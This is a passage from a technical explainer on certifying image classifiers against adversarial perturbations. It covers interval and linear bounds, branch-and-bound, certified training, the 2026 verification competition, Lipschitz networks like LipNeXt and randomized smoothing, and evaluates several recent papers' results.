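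The robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, which would include fog and sensor noise. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to these, and providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's behaviour, such as inputs designed to make a model err and attacks on training data. It calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks where appropriate.

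The division in Article 15 matches the difference between a changed environment and an input chosen by an attacker, but the article sets no accuracy threshold, perturbation size or required certificate for either. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and technical standards. A provider could therefore meet the robustness requirement partly with a fallback that hands control to a person. The Tesla investigation shows that such a fallback depends on detecting the problem in time, although Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which come under separate EU vehicle rules.

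Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 15 takes effect on August 2, 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Postponement requires an amendment to the Act, so providers can find the date that binds them in the current consolidated text.

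## Certificates from bounding the network's computation

One way to certify a label is to bound each value the network computes, from the pixels through to the class scores, over all inputs in the perturbation set, and then check that the correct class always has the highest score. Unlike randomized smoothing, this approach needs no random samples.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the simplest such method, gives every number in the network a lowest and a highest possible value. A very small network is enough to show how it works. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

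h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

output = h1 − h2

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. Suppose the label is "panda" if the output is above 0.5 and "gibbon" otherwise. For the inputs 0.6 and 0.4, h1 is 1.0, h2 is 0.2 and the output is 0.8, so the label is "panda".

Now let each input move by up to 0.1. The intervals pass through the network as follows:

1. x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5.
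2. x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. x1 − x2 is lowest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and highest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Neither can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and these are also the intervals for h1 and h2.
3. The output is lowest when h1 is low and h2 is high, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. It is highest at 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The lower limit of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method cannot certify the label, even though the label is safe. Neither ReLU changes its input, so the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0. An output of 0.4 would require x1 to be 0.5 in the first hidden unit and 0.7 in the second. The intervals allow this because they record each unit's range but not that both units depend on the same inputs.

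A certification method is sound if it certifies only safe labels. Interval bounds are sound because the true range always lies inside the calculated one. A method is complete if it also certifies every safe label, so a refusal to certify means an adversarial example exists. Interval bounds are not complete, as the example shows. They are also loose, meaning the calculated range is wider than the true one. In the example it is twice as wide, and in a deep network the excess can grow with every layer.

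Interval bounds are fast to compute. In their survey of certification methods, Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer, which is about as much work as a few ordinary predictions. On an ImageNet network without special training, however, the bounds are too wide to certify anything.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence between units that intervals lose. It describes each unit by a formula in the earlier units and substitutes the input limits only at the end. In the example, the formulas combine to 2 × x2, which gives the true range of 0.6 to 1.0 and certifies the label.

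The formulas are less simple when a ReLU can be either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero) within the perturbation set. Suppose that each input can move by 0.14. Then x1 − x2 lies between −0.08 and 0.48, and h2 is no longer a straight-line function of it. It stays at zero up to zero and then rises. A relaxation encloses this bent line between straight ones. The upper line joins its two ends:

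h2 ≤ 6/7 × (x1 − x2 + 0.08)

This line gives 0 when x1 − x2 is −0.08, and 0.48 when it is 0.48. A high h2 makes the output low, so substituting the upper line gives a lower limit on the output:

output ≥ (x1 + x2) − 6/7 × (x1 − x2 + 0.08) = (x1 + 13 × x2 − 0.48) / 7

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are at their lowest, 0.46 and 0.26, where it equals 0.48. Interval bounds would give a minimum of only 0.24. The true minimum is 0.52, so the label is still safe, but the relaxation's bound is just below the threshold.

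Such misses are hard to avoid. According to Li and colleagues, even the tightest method that relaxes each ReLU separately usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete method would. It can also take hours or days for a single CIFAR-10 image. Practical tools such as CROWN use fewer lines to bound each ReLU, which makes the bounds even looser but quicker to propagate from layer to layer.

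### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are not tight enough, branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. In the example with movements of 0.14, only the ReLU in h2 is undecided, so there are two:

- **On (x1 ≥ x2):** the output is 2 × x2, which is at least 0.52.
- **Off (x1 < x2):** h2 is zero, so the output is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.72.

Every allowed input falls into one of the two cases, and the output is above 0.5 in both, so the label is certified. If a case were still undecided, the method would split another ReLU. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the exact minimum is easy to compute, so branch-and-bound is complete if it has enough time. If inputs could move by 0.16 instead, it would find a real adversarial example, such as the input (0.6, 0.24), where the output is 0.48.

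Checking every case can be impractical because thirty undecided ReLUs allow more than a billion combinations of on and off. With good bounds, a verifier can settle most of these in large groups, but some images still need many splits. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Li and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

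In practice, engineers set a time limit. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, that image counts as uncertified, even though the network may be robust there. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers could handle networks of about 10,000 neurons, or about 100,000 if training had made them easier to verify.

### Training a network that is easier to verify

Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. It lowers the loss on the worst perturbation that an attack finds, which may be less harmful than the worst one that exists. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation. It passes intervals through the network and computes the loss from the lowest score they allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class. As training reduces this loss, the weights shift towards values that keep the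 intervals narrow.

Training on these bounds lowers clean accuracy because it changes the weights to guard against a calculated worst case that may be impossible, like the output of 0.4 in the example. Networks trained with linear relaxations consistently do worse than those trained with plain intervals, even though their tighter bounds should in theory help. One explanation is that the loss from tighter bounds changes less smoothly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

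More recent methods make the interval loss less strict by combining it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses. SABR runs an attack, draws a small box around the adversarial example it finds, and passes only that box through the network. The combined loss is no longer a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the network is robust, and a separate verifier has to certify the finished network.

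Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, propose a variant called AD-CERT. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a "student" of the same design to minimise

(1 − α) × [gap between the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image and the student's for an attacked copy] + α × [interval loss],

where α sets the balance. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class pulls further ahead, so training never stops pushing for a bigger lead. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "panda" 80% and "gibbon" 10%, the ideal lead is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1 points. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

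The table compares teachers and students. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

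At 8/255, the student is almost 20 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on clean images, but its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point, between 35.8% and 36.7%. The teacher's robust accuracy is known less precisely. Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With so small a sample, the share of images it could certify in that time could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, if the ten were typical.

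The student's 36.7% accuracy under attack is less than half the RobustBench record of 75.28%. The record network is much larger and had far more training data, so certification does not account for the whole difference. But a user who wants a proof currently has to accept a much less accurate network.

### How much certified training has improved

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network on the benchmarks they tested. The margins are small, and the ranking depends on how carefully researchers tuned the competing methods. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report results for only one choice of settings. If one network has 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and another has 75% and 63%, neither is better on both measures.

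Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare methods across whole ranges of settings. For each method, an automatic search looks for the Pareto front, the set of results where neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. The search uses a quick, incomplete verifier because fully verifying every candidate would take too long. The search often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress is much smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially for larger perturbations. No method was best everywhere, but SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

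Their criticism seems to apply to AD-CERT too. In the table, each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy. The first four rows come from Melis and colleagues, who took the figures for other methods from earlier work. CC-DIST is another method that learns from a teacher. The last row shows networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for a verification competition:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
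|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen's networks | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% | 41.2% / 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older method with better settings beats AD-CERT on both clean and certified accuracy. In the other two columns, AD-CERT certifies 0.3 to 0.4 points more but is less accurate on clean images. Mixing in adversarial training raised both accuracies by about 8 points or more at the smaller perturbation sizes. At 8/255, every method in the table has a certified accuracy within 0.6 points of plain intervals.

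### The 2026 verification competition

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all of them on machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the results for 13 tools.

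The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its team had won for the fourth consecutive time in 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Vibecheck came second with 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Vibecheck had no incorrect results and α,β-CROWN had one. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94, though this count includes missing counterexamples as well as false claims.

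The 94% success rate of α,β-CROWN partly reflects easy tasks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 46% of them. Progress is clearer on the competition's oldest problems, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying some of their properties originally took days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks with a limit of under two minutes per task.

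The hardest image tasks came from Kaulen's certified networks. On 60 selected images, α,β-CROWN produced 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and left 22 undecided. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so all the proofs here depended on more than basic linear bounds. The selection is slightly biased against α,β-CROWN, because it includes 18 images that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

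Time limits can also distort comparisons between networks. Kaulen's ordinary network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version has 60.3%. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the ordinary network and 14.3% for the wider one, so they could be robust on up to 72.6% and 74.6% of images, respectively. The wider network's lower certified accuracy may only mean that it is harder to verify.

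All of these networks are small by current standards. One benchmark uses vision transformers, the design behind many large image models, but limits them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible. These small transformers have a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Such verification is practical for a small controller with a few inputs, but it is still far from practical for today's large vision models.

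### Dividing the lead by the Lipschitz constant

Another kind of certificate avoids tracking individual units. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant K, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Take a classifier with two labels, which gives one label if its score f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative. To switch the label, a perturbation has to move the score all the way to zero, and each unit of perturbation moves it by at most K. The certified radius is therefore

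radius = |f(x)| / K.

In the small network above, the score is the output of 0.8 minus the threshold of 0.5, which is 0.3. The output changes fastest where it equals 2 × x2, so K is 2 for input changes measured by their ℓ2 size. The certified radius is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15. This radius is exact, because lowering x2 from 0.4 to 0.25 brings the output to the threshold. The certificate also covers the original set, where each input moves by up to 0.1, because the corners of that set are about 0.14 from its centre.

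With more than two classes, the calculation compares the top class with each of the others and uses the smallest radius. Once K is known, the calculation requires only one ordinary prediction.

Finding K is the hard part. The usual shortcut is to multiply the layers' constants, each of which is the most that the layer can stretch any change passing through it. The product is always a valid upper limit on K, but it can be far too high because it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as possible. Suppose that one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers return exactly what they received, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is four times too small. After ten such pairs, it would be about a million times too small.

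This loss disappears if a layer stretches all directions equally. In the small network, the first layer stretches every direction by √2 and the second layer's constant is also √2, so their product equals the true K of 2. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so its constant is exactly 1, as is the constant of any product of such matrices. Many robust networks therefore use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal layers.

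Limiting how much a network can amplify differences also makes it harder to train. Earlier Lipschitz networks often fitted even the small CIFAR-100 dataset poorly. Most work on them uses the ℓ2 norm, but SortNet, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the ℓ∞ norm, shows that the approach can also work there. Melis and colleagues list its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 40.4%, compared with 35.8% for AD-CERT, with slightly better clean accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is lower than AD-CERT's, at 56.9% compared with 65.1%.

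### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters, when most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million. The main obstacle was keeping the matrices orthogonal during training, because an ordinary update adds a small amount to each weight, which makes the matrix no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly would be slow, so the training uses an approximation. Once per pass through the data, it corrects the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

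The network must also combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Convolutions normally do this with a weighted sum of nearby values, but Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the channel and may change its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. Removing the shifts reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. In place of ReLU, the network takes the absolute value of some channels, which avoids setting negative values to zero.

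The ImageNet results are below. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii, so no single model has both sets of figures. A dash means that they list no result:

| Model | Parameters | Clean / certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Clean / certified at ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++, with synthetic images | 83 million | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
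| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt model's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that of the best BRONet, although it has about 23 times as many parameters. It was trained without the synthetic images that BRONet used, and it is 4.7 points more accurate on clean images. The gain at radius 1 is much larger, at 8.2 points, but the only earlier model listed at that radius is the 51-million-parameter LiResNet, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the better design and how much from the greater size.

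Other results suggest that a better architecture and a larger model both help. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, a LipNeXt model with 64 million parameters reached 45.9% certified accuracy at radius 108/255, against 42.5% for a BRONet of similar size and almost the same clean accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt's layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but making the network deeper than 32 layers added little. A larger model can also do worse when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10, the larger model certified fewer images at radius 108/255 than the smaller one until Hu and colleagues added synthetic images.

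These radii are small. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps to a single colour value, or less than a tenth of a step to every value. A radius of 1 allows about two thirds of a step to every value. The perturbation that turned the panda into a gibbon moved every value by about one step, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 at this resolution, so neither radius would cover it. The certificates rule out closer errors, such as the one at distance 0.024 that Ford and colleagues found for an ordinary network.

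## Certificates from averaging predictions over random noise

Bounding a network's computation gets harder as the network grows, because the method has to follow every layer. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box instead. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. This majority vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier:

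g(x) = the class c with the largest P[f(x + noise) = c],

where f is the original network, or base classifier, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for such votes, but their radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify. Suppose that the base classifier labels a noisy copy "panda" with probability pA, and gives every other label with probability at most pB. The smoothed classifier then answers "panda" for every change with an ℓ2 size below

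R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

As before, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Since the probabilities sum to 1, pB is at most 1 − pA, and using this limit simplifies the formula to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If we also knew that no other label got more than 4% of the votes, the first formula would give a radius of 0.76.

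The certificate applies to the vote and not to the base classifier, which may still mislabel an image extremely close to the original.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose there are only two labels and an attacker changes the image x by δ. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, and the label stays "panda" if the base classifier still calls more than half of them "panda". We know only that it does so for 90% of the copies around x. The proof therefore uses the worst case, which is the classifier that calls 90% of the copies around x "panda" but as few as possible around x + δ.

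That network has to label a region "panda" that contains 90% of the noise around x but as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. The region should contain the points with the highest ratio of likelihood under the first noise to likelihood under the second. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it falls steadily in that direction. The worst region is therefore a half-space, bounded by a plane perpendicular to δ and containing x. To contain 90% of the noise around x, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.64, from x in the direction of δ.

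Moving the centre towards this boundary lowers the probability of "panda" to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the ℓ2 size of the change.

A change of 0.3 leaves 75% of the votes for "panda", and a change of 0.64 leaves exactly half. Any other network that gives "panda" 90% of the votes before the change will keep at least as many afterward. With more than two labels, the same argument limits how far another label's share can rise, and the general formula gives the distance at which the two shares could become equal.

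This is the half-space formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For an ordinary network the estimate is exact only if the boundary is flat, but for the smoothed classifier it is a guaranteed minimum whatever the boundary's shape. No method can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the half-space network has the same vote shares and changes its label just beyond R. Real networks often keep the same label farther out. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found an error within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

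*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a shorter proof that connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks. The proof shows that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the image. Dividing Φ⁻¹(pA) by this Lipschitz constant gives σΦ⁻¹(pA) again. The noise level alone sets the constant, so smoothing doesn't need to constrain every layer as LipNeXt does.

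### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a deep network, so the certification algorithm estimates it by sampling. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for pA from this count, at 99.9% confidence.
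4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the top label in the first batch may be there partly by luck, which tends to make its share of that batch too high. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "panda", the lower limit for pA is about 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63, just below the ideal 0.64. If the algorithm used only 100 copies and 90 of them got the label, the radius would be below 0.4.

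In use, the algorithm receives only one image, which an attacker may already have changed. The certificate still helps. If the received image has a radius of 0.63 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original image lies within the radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the base classifier might still give another label very rarely. The lower limit on the top label's probability is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, no image can get a radius above 1.9, however robust the classifier is. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum only to about 4.35σ.

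In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the algorithm abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit the abstention rule by moving an image almost to the certified radius. The true majority label stays the same there, but the vote may be so close that the algorithm abstains.

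### Why the noise is so much larger than the radius

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 puts a typical copy at an ℓ2 distance of about 194 from the original, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. But only the noise along the attacker's chosen direction matters, and its standard deviation there is 0.5. A change of 0.64 therefore shifts the cloud of noisy copies by 1.3 standard deviations in that direction. The clouds around the original and the changed image still share about 52% of their probability, which limits how much the vote can change.

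In the formula, more noise gives a larger radius, but more noise also hides the object and lowers pA. The base classifier therefore has to learn to recognise objects in heavy noise, usually by training on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing at σ = 0.5 with and without such training. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier correctly labelled and could certify, at any radius however small, 56.5% of images with noise training and 0.4% without.

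Cohen and colleagues trained separate ImageNet classifiers for several noise levels, all based on ResNet-50. These are their 2019 results, with the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so even the mildest noise lowers accuracy by nine points. The classifier with σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most 0.95, so it cannot reach 1.0. The certified accuracies come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four points.

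High resolution can somewhat increase the certified radius. If each block of 4 by 4 pixels is nearly the same colour, averaging the block cuts the noise to a quarter and loses little of the picture, so a large image can withstand a larger σ than a small copy of it.

### Better base classifiers

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so researchers can improve the certificates by improving the network, without changing the proof. Salman and colleagues did this with adversarial training. Their attack looks for a change to the image that lowers the correct label's average probability over several noisy copies, so it targets the vote rather than the network's answer to any one copy. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the attacked image. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it does not prepare the network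 for the noise.

With the same ResNet-50 design, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. Pre-training on other images and using extra unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63% at radius 0.5, but hardly helped at radius 1.0.

Another approach puts a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the same guarantee applies. Diffusion purification also combines a diffusion model with a classifier, but it provides no certificate.

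Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, tested a denoiser with a large vision transformer on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5, this combination had a certified accuracy of 51.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.2% at radius 0.75, compared with 47.6% and 41.1% for a noise-trained ResNet-50. The transformer had five times as many noisy copies per image, which may explain a small part of its lead.

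Lin and colleagues list still higher figures for UCAN, a 2025 method, at 58.9% for radius 0.5 and 50.1% for radius 1.0. But UCAN uses asymmetric noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others, so the certified set is an ellipsoid. These figures are comparable with the others only if the radius refers to the ellipsoid's narrowest direction.

Even the older results compare well with those of networks that have built-in guarantees. At radius 1.0, the 2019 classifier certifies 37% of ImageNet images, while LipNeXt, one such network with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its guarantee has no failure probability.

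### Reducing the number of samples

An algorithm can save time without weakening the guarantee by stopping sampling once the result is clear. Ordinary confidence limits are not valid if the algorithm checks them repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment. A confidence sequence is a set of limits that stay valid however often the algorithm checks them. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 method of this kind cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with practically the same certified accuracy.

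Lin and colleagues went further with Laplace-bridged smoothing, which replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. The method runs the network once and measures how its internal features respond to small changes in the pixels. From this it estimates the average and spread of the class scores under noise, and converts them into a simple probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes little computation, and uses the resulting lower limit in the usual formula for the radius. The time per ImageNet image fell to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

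The paper describes the guarantee as preserved, but the confidence limit accounts for chance in sampling from the simple distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. A theorem in the paper bounds this difference when the spread of the scores is small, but does not provide a corrected radius.

The method, which uses networks trained without noise, is reported to certify 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. When the researchers sampled the real votes of networks trained without noise, at the same σ, the correct label had a certifiable majority for only 8.4% of images. Unless the two tests used very different networks, most of the new certificates cannot be true of the vote they are supposed to describe. They are unlikely to be true of the unsmoothed network either. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Amini and colleagues attacked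 had an accuracy of 0% under changes of 4/255 per pixel value, whose ℓ2 size is at most 0.87, within the 1.0 radius. The method is therefore better understood as a fast estimate than as a certificate.

### Learning to predict the radius

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) collect the classifier's votes on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from a single pass on the clean image.

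The surrogate sometimes overestimates the winning share, so the method subtracts a correction from each of its predictions. The correction is calculated on a separate set of calibration images. For each image, the error is the surrogate's prediction minus the lower limit found by real sampling, and the correction is set large enough to cover most of these errors. If the surrogate predicts 0.93 for a new image and the correction is 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.88), or 0.29.

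The method certified the correct label for 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 70.9% for full sampling. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 27.4% and 28.0%. Once the surrogate is prepared, each image needs one run of it, but the preparation takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

The guarantee is weaker than full sampling's in two ways. Full sampling can limit the failure probability for each image, whereas this method limits only the average over images from the same source as the calibration set, so the guarantee may fail much more often for some kinds of image. The main results also allow a total error of 25%, far above the usual 0.1%. For a fair comparison, Park and colleagues allowed full sampling the same 25%, and they report stricter settings separately.

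The guarantee covers radii calculated for clean images but not for images that an attacker has already changed, because the changed images are not drawn from the calibration source. The surrogate is an ordinary network, so an attacker could look for an image on which it greatly overestimates the winning share.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues address this problem with ProxC, which gives a yes-or-no answer for one radius that the user fixes in advance, rather than estimating a radius. The label passes if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy of the input is above a threshold.

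To set the threshold, they run full smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and note which ones it fails to certify. Only these can lead to false approvals. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of them. To allow for attacks, they tighten the limit with the half-space formula. If the user accepts false approvals on 5% of inputs, the limit during calibration for radius r is

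Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% for a radius of 0.25, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The last limit is impossible to meet with 500 calibration images. The method counts one extra false approval to be safe, and one in 501 is already 0.2%. This explains the missing results in the last row of the table, which gives certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| ℓ2 radius | ResNet-50, full smoothing | ResNet-50, proxy | Denoiser and transformer, full smoothing | Denoiser and transformer, proxy |
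|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | – | 48.2% | – |

A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can also approve labels at radius 0.75. For ResNet-50, the standard proxy runs the network 51 times per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those runs are for the majority vote that picks the label. Running full smoothing on the images that the proxy rejects recovers the lost certificates, but at a radius of 0.14 this still takes 829 runs.

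ProxC gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over images rather than for each one. The proxy approves a changed label for at most 5% of all inputs, including attacked ones, but the share among approved inputs can be higher. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of the images for ResNet-50, so the guarantee alone would permit about one in six approvals to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was far lower, at 0.26% of all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

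### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems ignore noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Suppose that a system discards nine copies in ten, and 90% of the remaining ones say "panda". *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting 0.9 into the formula can produce a false certificate. The half-space argument limits how fast the probability of a fixed outcome can change as the image moves, but 0.9 is a ratio of two probabilities. It is the probability that a copy is both kept and labelled "panda" (0.09) divided by the probability that it is kept (0.1), and both change as the image moves.

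In a one-dimensional example of the error, the noise has σ = 1 and the only copies kept are those below −1, labelled "left", and those above 1, labelled "right". For an input of −0.1, "left" gets 57.6% of the kept votes, and the shortcut gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the vote ties at 0, only 0.1 away. The correct calculation uses the probabilities that a copy is kept and labelled "left" (0.184) or "right" (0.136). This gives a radius of ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, the distance to the tie.

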